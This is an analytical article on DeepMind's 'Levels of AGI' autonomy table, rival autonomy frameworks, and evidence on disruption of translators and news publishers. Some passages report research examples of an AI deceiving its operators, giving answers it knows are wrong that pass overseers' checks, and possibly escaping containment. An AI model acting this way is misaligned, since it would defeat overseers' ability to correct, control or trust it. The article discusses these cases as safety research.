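# Industry disruption and other risks by autonomy level in DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

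## The paper and its table of autonomy levels

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Researchers agree on little beyond that rough definition, and they dispute whether such a system already exists. In November 2023, eight researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a set of grades that might make these disagreements easier to discuss. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. It also grades how a person and an AI share a task, on a separate scale from 0 to 5, and lists a few example risks for each level above 0.

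"Levels of AGI" ties risk to capability and autonomy jointly, so understanding its risk placements requires both scales. Some of the placements look odd at first. Disruption of established industries, in which existing firms or trades lose revenue, customers or viability, appears at Autonomy Level 1, where a person fully controls the task and uses AI such as a grammar checker. Mass labor displacement, in which workers lose tasks or jobs to machines, appears only at Autonomy Level 4. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, appears at Autonomy Level 5, together with concentration of power.

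### What the authors wanted

Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author, directs research on human-AI interaction at Google DeepMind, which probably explains why a paper about defining AGI pays so much attention to how people use AI. Her co-authors are Allan Dafoe, Clement Farabet, Aleksandra Faust, Noah Fiedel, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Tris Warkentin and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind. In a summary also titled *Levels of AGI*, Morris (2024) guessed that 100 AI experts asked to define AGI would give 100 related but different definitions. This disagreement makes it hard to compare two models and hard for a regulator to write a clear criterion.

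"Levels of AGI" is modelled on the levels of driving automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades cars from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full self-driving), so people who disagree about self-driving cars can at least agree on which level they are discussing. Morris and colleagues hoped to provide a similar common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress towards AGI.

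"Levels of AGI" analyses nine existing definitions of AGI and draws six principles from them, two of which matter for the autonomy table. One is to focus on potential rather than deployment, so the paper grades a system on what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. A laboratory could test a dangerous ability in a sealed-off environment and record the result without releasing the system. Because the capability grade leaves out deployment, the framework needs a separate scale for how people work with a system.

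The other principle is to define stages on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. Morris and colleagues saw value in studying extreme scenarios, but argued that stages would help policymakers identify earlier risks as well. The paper's risk table therefore starts with search engines.

### The capability scale

Generality takes two values. A narrow system handles a clearly bounded task or set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of them, including metacognitive tasks such as learning a new skill. Performance has five grades above "No AI", each of which compares the system with people:

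- Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Exceptional (Virtuoso in earlier versions of the paper): at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults
- Superhuman: better than all humans

The comparison group is people who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing competes with that of adults fluent in English.

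A full rating combines the two dimensions. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence, rates as Superhuman narrow AI because it does that one job better than the world's top scientists. A Competent AGI would have to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and might be far better than that on some. "Levels of AGI" rates the leading language models of September 2023, such as ChatGPT, as Emerging AGI. It rates them Competent at short essays and simple code, but Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and those that depend on getting facts right. The highest rating on both dimensions is Superhuman AGI, which the paper also calls artificial superintelligence (ASI).

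Morris and colleagues proposed no test for the AGI levels in their autonomy table, and there was no agreed way to measure them at the time. They left open which tasks count toward "general" and what share of those tasks a system must master. They guessed that the share would be very high but short of 100%, since individual people are not good at everything either. In May 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which treats the 2023 levels as a first step and adds a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI system should match.

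Even a good test would not settle how well a system performs when people use it. "Levels of AGI" estimated the image generator DALL-E 2 at Expert because it drew better than most people can, but said it might be only Competent in practice because most users struggled to write prompts that brought out its best work. Skilled prompt writers were selling their prompts in online marketplaces.

### The autonomy table

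The table below includes all of the original's example risks but only one example system per level (the original mostly has two or three). A capability "unlocks" an Autonomy Level when it makes that way of working possible or likely, but not necessary.

| Autonomy Level | Definition | Example system | AGI levels that unlock it | Example risks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (Autonomy Level 0) | A human does everything | Sketching with pencil on paper | No AI | None new (status quo risks) |
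| AI as a Tool (Autonomy Level 1) | A human has full control of the task and hands routine sub-tasks to AI | Revising writing with a grammar-checking program | Possible with Emerging narrow AI; likely with Competent narrow AI | De-skilling (such as over-reliance); disruption of established industries |
| AI as a Consultant (Autonomy Level 2) | AI does a substantial part of the work, but only when a human calls on it | Having a language model summarize a set of documents | Possible with Competent narrow AI; likely with Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust; radicalization; targeted manipulation |
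| AI as a Collaborator (Autonomy Level 3) | Human and AI collaborate as equals and coordinate goals and tasks interactively | Training as a chess player with a chess-playing AI | Possible with Emerging AGI; likely with Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Anthropomorphization (such as parasocial relationships); rapid societal change |
| AI as an Expert (Autonomy Level 4) | AI leads the interaction; a human guides it, gives feedback or does sub-tasks | Advancing scientific discovery with an AI system, as in protein folding | Possible with Exceptional narrow AI; likely with Expert AGI | Societal-scale ennui; mass labor displacement; decline of human exceptionalism |
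| AI as an Agent (Autonomy Level 5) | AI works with full autonomy | Personal assistants that run on AI and act autonomously | Likely with Exceptional AGI or Superhuman AGI (ASI) | Misalignment; concentration of power |

De-skilling is losing a skill because AI has taken over its practice. Anthropomorphization means treating a machine as if it were a person, and a parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment, like a viewer's to a television presenter. "Expert" has two meanings. At Autonomy Level 4 it is a role in which the AI leads and the human assists, while on the capability scale it means the 90th percentile.

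The last column of the table is headed "Example Risks Introduced". Its entries are examples, so a level may have risks that its row doesn't list. A risk introduced at one level presumably continues at higher levels, since a person can over-trust a fully autonomous assistant at least as easily as one that waits for questions.

Morris and colleagues gave none of the entries a probability or a severity. The rows are in order of autonomy, not danger, so the table does not rank radicalization, at Autonomy Level 2, as worse or more likely than industry disruption, at Autonomy Level 1. The entries also differ in kind. The same cell lists de-skilling, which happens to a person, and industry disruption, which happens to a market.

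"Levels of AGI" cites no study for any placement and describes no method for choosing the risks. In some rows, the example systems allow a guess at why a risk appears there. Autonomy Level 2 includes a sophisticated recommender system that supplies most of a person's entertainment, and radicalization and targeted manipulation are familiar worries about recommender systems. Autonomy Level 3 includes AI-generated personalities that people socialize with for fun, which fits the entry on parasocial relationships. The entry on industry disruption at Autonomy Level 1 is harder to explain, because the example systems are a search engine, a grammar checker and a translation app, and the paper does not name the industries.

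Morris and colleagues did not claim much for the table. According to its caption, the examples illustrate why designers should think carefully about human-AI interaction. Elsewhere in the paper, they called a more complete analysis of the risks at each level of capability "a critical step" towards a taxonomy that could guide safety research and policy, so they plainly did not think they had already done one.

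### Earlier scales of automation

In 1978, decades before language models, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-step scale of automation. At the lowest level, the human does the whole job. Further up, the computer suggests options or, higher still, carries one out if the human approves. At the top, it decides and acts on its own. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the idea by noting that a machine can take over gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each to a different degree. The SAE driving levels similarly grade how much of the driving the car does.

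Morris and colleagues called the work of Sheridan's group computer-centric because it frames automation as the amount of control a designer gives the computer. Their own scale grades the style of interaction between person and AI. The two kinds of scale are almost the same at the ends, where a human does everything or a machine works alone. They differ in the middle levels, where who starts the exchange and who sets its direction matter more on Morris and colleagues' scale than how much work the machine does. A language model that condenses a thousand pages into one may do nearly all the work, but it is a Consultant because it does nothing until someone asks. A chess program that trains a player is a Collaborator because the two work out goals and tasks as they go.

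"Levels of AGI" also draws support from Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who argued in 2020 that automation is not a zero-sum game and that a highly automated system can still leave people with a high degree of control. A phone camera, for example, sets focus and exposure by itself while the photographer decides what the picture is. Morris and colleagues described this view as compatible with theirs, and in spirit it is, but it is hard to express in a single column of levels. The human is fully in control at Autonomy Level 1 and the AI is fully autonomous at Autonomy Level 5, so human control seems to shrink with each level. A system that automated nearly everything under close human control would have no obvious row in the table.

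The best example in "Levels of AGI" of deliberately choosing a low autonomy level comes from driving. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, people may want one with no automation to teach a learner, hold a licensing exam, enjoy driving, or cope when sensors fail in extreme weather. Unlike the SAE levels, which describe what a car can do, the paper's Autonomy Levels describe how people choose to use a system, and they may choose different levels for the same system on different days.

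*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published later, takes the focus on interaction further by defining its five levels as roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Autonomy there means how far developers design an agent to act without the user's involvement, and they can choose a level even when the agent's capabilities stay fixed. "Consultant" refers to the user in this scale but to the AI in DeepMind's table.

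### The versions of the paper

Morris posted the first preprint on 4 November 2023 and an updated one on 5 January 2024, with extra references and, according to its note, minor clarifications. Two more versions followed on 22 May and 5 June 2024, and another in September 2025. In July 2024 the International Conference on Machine Learning published the work as a position paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), *Position*, under the longer title "Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI". Position papers argue for a view and need not report experiments, so the label fits a table of illustrative risks. The conference abstract keeps the promise of a common language but drops the comparison with driving levels.

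Morris and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that the styles of human-AI interaction, and the risks that go with them, might evolve as society adapts to AI. But the risk entries in their September 2025 text are the same as in January 2024, when they still marked fully autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". They did rename the second-highest performance grade from Virtuoso to Exceptional, so older discussions of the table use the earlier name.

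The entries also seem to date from the first version. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the table in *Import AI 348*, an issue of his newsletter, nine days after the preprint appeared (Clark, 2023). The risks he listed at Autonomy Levels 1, 4 and 5 match the later texts. The entries at Autonomy Levels 2 and 3 probably match too, since the January changes were minor. Clark summed up the table as showing which risks "creep in" as people apply more automation to a task. That summary is closer to Sheridan's idea of automation than to the paper's, and it leaves out capability, the other half of the paper's account of risk.

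## How the framework connects capability, autonomy and risk

According to "Levels of AGI", a system's capabilities determine which Autonomy Levels are realistic. People then choose one of those levels, and the way they use the system brings its own risks. Morris wrote in her January 2024 summary that the style of human-AI interaction "jointly with system capabilities determines risk".

### From capability to a way of working

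Morris and colleagues count a way of working as "unlocked" when it is possible or likely that people will deploy and adopt it successfully. Anyone can connect a weak model to a web browser and leave it to run unattended, but that doesn't unlock full autonomy in the paper's sense, because the model would mostly fail.

The thresholds are predictions, and they tend to be lower for general systems than for narrow ones. For example, people are likely to use narrow AI as a Consultant once it reaches the Expert level, but they are likely to use general AI this way at the Emerging level, two performance levels lower. This is because general systems perform unevenly across tasks, and people can rely on a language model for the tasks it does best. Morris and colleagues also thought that Autonomy Levels 3 to 5 might work well only if a system has certain metacognitive and social abilities, such as knowing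 when to ask a person for help.

A system's capability doesn't determine how people will use it. Expert narrow AI, for example, makes both Autonomy Level 2 and Autonomy Level 3 likely. The unlocking column for Autonomy Level 5 lists only general systems, but elsewhere "Levels of AGI" suggests that a car able to drive itself anywhere would be Exceptional or Superhuman narrow AI. Such a car seems fully autonomous in any ordinary sense. The Level 5 row may have been written with only broad assistants in mind.

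Designers and users then choose a level, which may be well below the maximum. Morris and colleagues gave reasons for choosing a low level but wrote little about pressure to choose a higher one. A company whose rivals hand over more control to AI may feel it has to do the same. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a later Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warned that competition could start a race to the bottom on safety and called for shared standards to prevent it.

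Risk also depends on how people choose to work with a system. Morris and colleagues called capabilities prerequisites for AI risks, but held that the interface, task, scenario and user also substantially affect those risks. The same language model can summarize documents for a lawyer, where the main risk in the table is over-trust, or act as a companion for a lonely teenager, where the main risk is parasocial attachment.

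### Risks that come with capability

Morris and colleagues assign risks to autonomy levels in a table and to AGI levels in a separate discussion just before it. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents, note that autonomy and capability rise together in *Levels of AGI*, but they discuss its example risks only by autonomy level.

| AGI level | Risks in the capability discussion |
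|---|---|
| Emerging and Competent AGI, and all narrow AI | Mostly risks from human actions, including accidental and malicious misuse; for the two AGI levels, also wrongly executed tasks |
| Expert AGI | Structural risks (harm from how AI changes institutions, markets or incentives), here economic disruption and job displacement; probably fewer wrongly executed tasks |
| Exceptional AGI and Superhuman AGI (ASI) | Existential and other extreme risks are most likely to emerge here |

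Some risks fall as capability rises because a better system makes fewer errors, even if it brings larger dangers of another kind. Two other risks in the paper depend on how AI develops and are not tied to a single level. If AI advances faster than diplomacy, the first country to build ASI might gain a military advantage that destabilizes international relations. A system that learns advanced chemical engineering before sound ethical reasoning could also be dangerous.

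Misalignment appears in both the capability discussion and the autonomy table. The capability discussion's example of an extreme risk is an AI that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks and deceives them to achieve a badly specified goal. The autonomy table lists misalignment at Autonomy Level 5, which the same AGI levels unlock. The top of each scale therefore describes the same systems, so it is hard to tell whether the risk comes from their capability or their autonomy.

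Misalignment can be a concern even when an Exceptional AGI is used as a Consultant that only answers questions, because it can deceive people by giving plausible answers to readers who trust it. Going by the autonomy table alone, misalignment would not yet be a concern at this level. Shah and colleagues illustrate misalignment with almost the same case, in which an AI system gives confident answers that stand up to scrutiny from human overseers, although it knows that they are wrong. Keeping a very capable system at a low Autonomy Level removes some of the ways it could do harm, but it can still deceive people.

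### One agent in five roles

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, uses a thought experiment to separate autonomy from capability. A user asks an agent for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The agent can browse the web, operate a computer, run code and write documents. Its model and tools stay fixed, and only the user's role changes.

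- Operator: The user plans the work. The agent suggests search terms, summarizes reports on request and completes lines of code.
- Collaborator: The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over any part at any time.
- Consultant: The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks the user which areas to explore and whether its references are reliable. The user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take over.
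- Approver: The agent works alone until it needs a password, an access key or a yes to its proposed report format.
- Observer: The agent turns the request into a finished report. The user can read its activity logs or shut it off, and nothing else.

If the agent invents a reference, a collaborator can notice and take over the search, while an observer finds out from the logs or the finished report, if at all. Feng, McDonald and Zhang did not run the agent or measure any harm, so the example does not show how much the risk varies with the user's role.

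They concluded that powerful capabilities make for effective agents at every level, not just the higher ones "as suggested by prior frameworks". They cite two such frameworks, including "Levels of AGI". The criticism doesn't fit that paper's text, because Morris and colleagues wrote that capabilities unlock styles of interaction "but do not determine them". It is fairer to the paper's table, which puts narrow AI beside Autonomy Level 1 and the most capable AGI beside Autonomy Level 5, and so can look like a list of which systems belong at which level.

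Feng, McDonald and Zhang disagree with the DeepMind framework about whether high autonomy needs high capability. They think a fairly weak agent can act autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator might run in the background all day, processing sums without supervision. The DeepMind table has no obvious place for such an agent, since Autonomy Level 5 requires at least Exceptional AGI. They seem right, since much ordinary software already runs unattended.

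"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" also describes a case in which a step up in autonomy adds almost no risk. Some AI companies' safety frameworks set danger thresholds at the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously, such as generating revenue. An observer-level agent that earns money by itself crosses the threshold. An approver-level agent that fails without a user's approval may not, but if it needs only one click, it is about as risky. In DeepMind's table, the second agent would probably sit at Autonomy Level 4, because a human still plays some part, but the table first lists misalignment as a risk at Level 5.

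Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose measuring autonomy by first having an agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user begins to approve or reject its actions, then offers advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least user involvement the agent needs to pass determines its level. The test therefore measures what the agent can manage, which is close to what Morris and colleagues mean by unlocking. This makes it a slightly odd test for a framework that treats autonomy as a design decision.

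### Misalignment at Autonomy Level 5

Morris and colleagues write that their definition of Autonomy Level 5 implies a system that can act in an aligned way without continuous human oversight and can determine when to consult people. The first risk they list at that level is misalignment. Taken literally, the definition rules out this risk, because a misaligned system would not count as Autonomy Level 5.

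The best way to reconcile Autonomy Level 5's definition with its risk column is probably to treat alignment as something that deployers assume. They give a system full autonomy because they believe it is aligned, and the risk is that they are wrong. When AI is a Tool or a Consultant, a person has a chance to catch a bad output before acting on it. At Autonomy Level 5 nobody checks continuously, so a mistaken belief does more harm. This reading also fits the definition of unlocking as successful deployment, because the risk column then describes what happens when deployment fails.

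But on this reading, the unlocking column is incomplete because it lists only AGI levels. A system could outperform 99% of skilled adults and still pursue aims its users never intended. Morris and colleagues did want AGI tests to cover some skills that support alignment, such as modelling users accurately, but an accurate model of a user would also help a system deceive that user.

Alternatively, the system might be aligned with its user but not with everyone else. A personal assistant that faithfully serves one person can still harm others, which would explain why concentration of power appears in the same cell. But the paper gives this reading little support, because its example of misalignment is an AI that deceives its own operators. The mismatch between the two passages may also be an oversight.

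The clause about consulting people makes Autonomy Level 5 less independent than "fully autonomous" suggests. A system that can identify when to consult people is closer to the approver-level agent in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* than to the observer-level agent, whose user can give it no input except to shut it off.

### Two rival accounts of autonomy and risk

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face put far more weight on autonomy. They argue that risks to people increase as users cede more control to an agent. Their scale measures how far a model controls the program it runs in, from models whose output has no effect on what the program does next to models that write and run new code.

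"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" draws 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, from statements about agents in research, product marketing, industry surveys and news, and considers how each fares as autonomy rises. Risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy. Security risk changes most at the top level, because below it developers control which code the agent can use and can block it from contacting third parties. Efficiency can improve or worsen. Seven of the 14 values carry some risk at every level, because the risk comes from the underlying model. One of the seven is humanlikeness, since even a program that only prints a model's replies can seem human to its users. DeepMind's table, by contrast, introduces anthropomorphization at Autonomy Level 3.

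A false alarm in 1980 also illustrates the case for keeping people in control. Computer systems indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

Mitchell and colleagues expect inaccuracy to do more damage as autonomy rises, because mistakes cascade. In the DeepMind paper, Morris and colleagues expect errors to fall as capability rises. They can both be right. Suppose that each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. An agent that takes 100 steps with nobody checking will get all of them right about 37% of the time. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, that rises to about 90%. Capability raises the success rate of each step and autonomy increases the number of unchecked steps, so a risk estimate should account for both.

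Mitchell and colleagues mostly describe risks that grow with autonomy. The DeepMind researchers assume in their table that new kinds of risk appear as well. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) gives this some support by tracing failures across five levels of autonomy. Perception errors, for instance, progress from confusion over a prompt at the second level to hallucinated internal sensing at the fifth. The survey sorts failures by cause and severity but does not measure how often they happen.

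Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as one of four dimensions of AI agents, alongside goal complexity, generality and efficacy. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. They rated four systems from 0 to 5 on each dimension.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
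|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tool use | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, has the same autonomy rating as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model that could operate a browser and other software. A regulator who looked only at autonomy would therefore treat the two alike, even though their risks differ. AlphaGo chooses its moves without human oversight, but they affect only a game of Go, while Claude could act on other people's computer systems.

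The efficacy rating comes from a grid that combines the agent's impact, from observation only to comprehensive, with its environment, which can be simulated, mediated by people or physical. An agent with tightly constrained powers in the physical world scores 3, the same as one with intermediate powers that must act through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grid a heuristic, and the ratings are their own judgments.

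Using the DeepMind paper's two scales together would separate AlphaGo from Claude, since AlphaGo is narrow and Claude is general, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees. Their main addition is efficacy. The same autonomous agent is close to harmless in a simulation and dangerous in control of a power grid, even though its AGI level and Autonomy Level are the same in both. "Levels of AGI" mentions task and scenario as influences on risk but does not grade them.

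Efficacy also leads to a different view of full autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think full autonomy is undesirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are limited and robustly aligned. Mitchell and colleagues make no such exception. The exception seems reasonable for an agent confined to a simulation, as long as it stays confined, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that some safety researchers worry a highly capable agent could escape.

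### What later work adopted

When Google DeepMind set out its approach to AGI safety in April 2025, it kept the capability scale but did not sort risks by autonomy. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the blog post announcing the new approach, present "Levels of AGI" as earlier work on classifying capabilities and assessing risks. The full paper by Shah and colleagues takes Exceptional AGI as the level to prepare for and divides risks into four areas:

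- Misuse: a user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent
- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without knowing that it will
- Structural risks: harm arises from interactions among people, organizations or AI systems, and changing one person's behavior or one system would not have prevented it

Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both papers, so the new approach was very likely deliberate. It groups risks by what might prevent them, such as restricted access for malicious users, or better training and monitoring for misaligned AI. An Autonomy Level is less useful to an engineer choosing a safeguard.

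The four areas don't match the levels in the autonomy table one to one. Several risks in the table, from industry disruption at Autonomy Level 1 to concentration of power at Autonomy Level 5, look structural. Shah and colleagues put structural risks outside their paper's scope because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions that a developer can't supply. They also exclude mistakes, because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe ones unlikely. One of their remedies for mistakes is to improve AI capabilities, which is consistent with the 2023 prediction about errors.

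DeepMind's later approach to misalignment keeps part of the reasoning behind the autonomy table. Its second line of defense, in case training has failed to align the AI, is to treat it as an untrusted insider, monitor it and limit what it can access. As in the autonomy table, the developer controls risk through how people deploy a system as well as through what it can do.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives organizations a scheme for sorting the agents they build into risk tiers. It cites "Levels of AGI" as a precedent but adopts the user roles of Feng, McDonald and Zhang. Operator and collaborator map to low risk, consultant and approver to medium, and observer to high. The difference between an approver and an observer may be only one click, but it moves an agent from medium to high risk.

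Another part of the scheme reduces this problem. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on up to 12 dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and the authority to act, and a single 3 puts the agent in the high tier. An approver-level agent with full authority to execute transactions would be in that tier anyway.

No single autonomy scale has become standard. In September 2026, Lassiter and Bent described four, including one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) based on whether a person must approve an action or can only step in to stop it. The same level number can mean different things on different scales. On Morris and colleagues' scale, Level 3 means that the AI acts as a collaborator. On Feng, McDonald and Zhang's, it means that the user acts as a consultant. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, it means that the system does most tasks alone but needs human input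 for critical decisions.

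## Industry disruption and job loss: the economic risks in the table

Three entries in the autonomy table concern the economy: industry disruption, rapid societal change and mass labor displacement. They can occur separately. For example, a firm can lose its customers while employment in its trade grows, or cut staff while its revenue rises.

### Where the text and the table differ

"Levels of AGI" mentions economic risks in several other places and doesn't always assign them to the same AGI level.

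| Entry in the autonomy table | AI that makes its Autonomy Level likely | Related statement elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of established industries (Autonomy Level 1) | Competent narrow AI | Expert AGI is likely to bring economic disruption |
| Rapid societal change (Autonomy Level 3) | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Competent AGI may precipitate rapid societal change |
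| Mass labor displacement (Autonomy Level 4) | Expert AGI | Expert AGI is likely to bring job displacement; OpenAI's threshold of labor replacement better matches Exceptional AGI |

The table and the text differ most on disruption, which first appears with narrow tools in the table and with Expert AGI in the text. They probably refer to different scales. The table refers to particular industries, and one good tool may be enough to disrupt one. The text describes "more and more industries" reaching the point where machines can substitute for human labor, which seems to mean the whole economy, though the wording also implies that some industries get there earlier.

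Some tension remains. "Levels of AGI" predicts in the same discussion that the risks of narrow AI will come mostly from human actions such as misuse. But a translation agency can go out of business if enough people use an app to translate their letters, which isn't misuse.

The statements about jobs are easier to reconcile. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and many workers could lose their jobs before AI reaches that threshold.

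Rapid societal change is the vaguest of the three entries. Morris and colleagues did not say which parts of society would change or how fast, so it is hard to think of evidence that would count against this entry. It is also unclear why working with AI as an equal would bring such change. Competent AGI, which makes that way of working likely, seems a better explanation, and the caption to the paper's capability table gives the same one.

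### How a tool can disrupt an industry

An Autonomy Level describes how one person shares a task with AI, while industry disruption results from many people using AI. An office manager who translates a supplier's letter with an app has full control of the task. If thousands of office managers do the same, translation agencies lose customers, and the translators have no control over this because they aren't the ones using the app.

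A simple calculation, which is not from the paper, illustrates why disruption and job loss don't always occur together. Suppose customers order 1,000 translation jobs a year and each takes 10 hours, or 10,000 hours in total. A new tool cuts each job to 6 hours, and competition pushes the price down by the same 40%. That price cut is realistic, since in 2023 Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* put hybrid machine-and-human translation at about 40% cheaper.

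Lower prices bring in more orders. How many more depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which orders rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant, the number of orders becomes 1,000 × 0.6^(−e). Each order takes 6 hours, so total hours are 10,000 × 0.6^(1−e).

| Elasticity (e) | Translation jobs | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1,290 | about 7,750 |
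| 1 | about 1,670 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | about 2,150 | about 12,900 |

In every row, an agency that ignores the tool still needs 10 hours for a job that takes its rivals 6, so it has to sell at a loss or lose customers. Translators as a group lose work only if e is below 1. When e is 1.5, they have 29% more work, although some old firms may have closed. The rows differ only in how customers respond to the price, with the same tool and Autonomy Level throughout.

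### Translators

Machine translation is the best test of the Autonomy Level 1 entry because the paper uses a translation app, which is narrow AI, as an example. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labor markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. Translator employment did worse where more people adopted the app. Demand for every foreign language they studied, including Spanish, Chinese and German, fell as machine translation improved.

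Places that adopt a translation app quickly may be unusual in other ways, so Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts adoption but should not affect translators' jobs by any other route. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. Both methods supported the main result.

In an essay for Convoco, the two researchers estimated that about 28,000 fewer translator jobs emerged between 2010 and 2023 than they would have expected. Because these jobs were never created, a translator who kept working throughout might not have noticed the loss. The industry's revenue rose about 10%, from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. US consumer prices rose about 18% over the same period, so real revenue fell slightly unless the figures already allow for inflation. Either way, translators seem to have done worse than the companies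 that sell translation.

According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the number of translators has fallen markedly in the last five years, and their share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak. The article attributes an earlier slowdown in growth to Google Translate and suggests that newer AI products have had a larger effect. Because those products include general language models, which people can use at higher Autonomy Levels, the recent fall is weaker evidence about Autonomy Level 1 than the earlier slowdown is.

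### Search engines and publishers

The paper's search engine example is harder to assign to a single Autonomy Level. For about two decades, search engines sent readers to publishers, whose pages made searching worthwhile. A list of links leaves the user to choose and read the sources, which fits Autonomy Level 1. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its results page, do much of that reading. This is close to the paper's Autonomy Level 2 example of a language model summarizing documents, except that the summary appears without a separate request. The user can still scroll past the summary to the links, so the same page now supports two Autonomy Levels.

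Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured how Google's AI summaries affect publishers. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for one randomly chosen group, while for another it removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Most participants did not guess what the study was about.

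Summaries appeared, or would have appeared, on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked an average of 0.61 unpaid links without the summary and 0.38 with it, a drop of 38%. On the remaining searches, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. People did not search more to make up for the lost clicks, and they rated their search experience about the same with and without the summaries. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the drop in clicks at 39.8% and reported that links inside the summaries accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

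Clicks fell mainly in searches where the summary sat at the top of the page. Google did not place summaries at random, so the kinds of question people asked could explain some of this. The pattern still fits Morris and colleagues' view that risk depends on the interface as well as the system's capability. The experiment supports that view more directly, because the extension changed only what people saw, not the capability of Google's AI.

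Traffic figures show a larger decline. Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steep a drop as the year before, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat reported in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Media leaders surveyed by the Reuters Institute had predicted that a similar fall, of 43%, would take three years, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*.

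AI summaries probably account for only part of this. If they appear on 42% of searches and cut clicks by 38%, total clicks fall by about 16%, assuming people would otherwise click equally often on all searches. Many summaries were also in place before July 2025. Some readers have presumably moved their questions to chatbots. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study by Nicolas Padilla and three colleagues, who followed 2,041 people as they started using chatbots in the first year of the technology. Their use of search engines barely changed for about five months, then fell by 21.7%. Traffic to the 500 largest websites held up, but traffic to the smallest sites, which together made up a quarter of the total, fell by 41.8%.

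Search referrals also fell most for small publishers in Chartbeat's data, dropping 60% over two years, compared with 47% for medium-sized publishers and 22% for large ones, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Total page views fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considered normal for a year without major elections. Larger publishers have replaced some of the lost visits with readers who come directly or through apps and email. Chatbots supply less than 1% of referrals, so they have replaced few of the lost visits.

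Lost visits can become lost revenue and jobs. The news site Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff. Rijo (2026) reported in *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* that Ziff Davis, a large digital publisher, lost 37% of its Google referrals. Journalists tend to pick striking cases, so these two companies may not be typical. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks were "relatively stable" and blamed reports of decline on flawed methods. Agarwal and Sen's experiment is strong evidence that the summaries have some effect, although it did not measure Google's total clicks.

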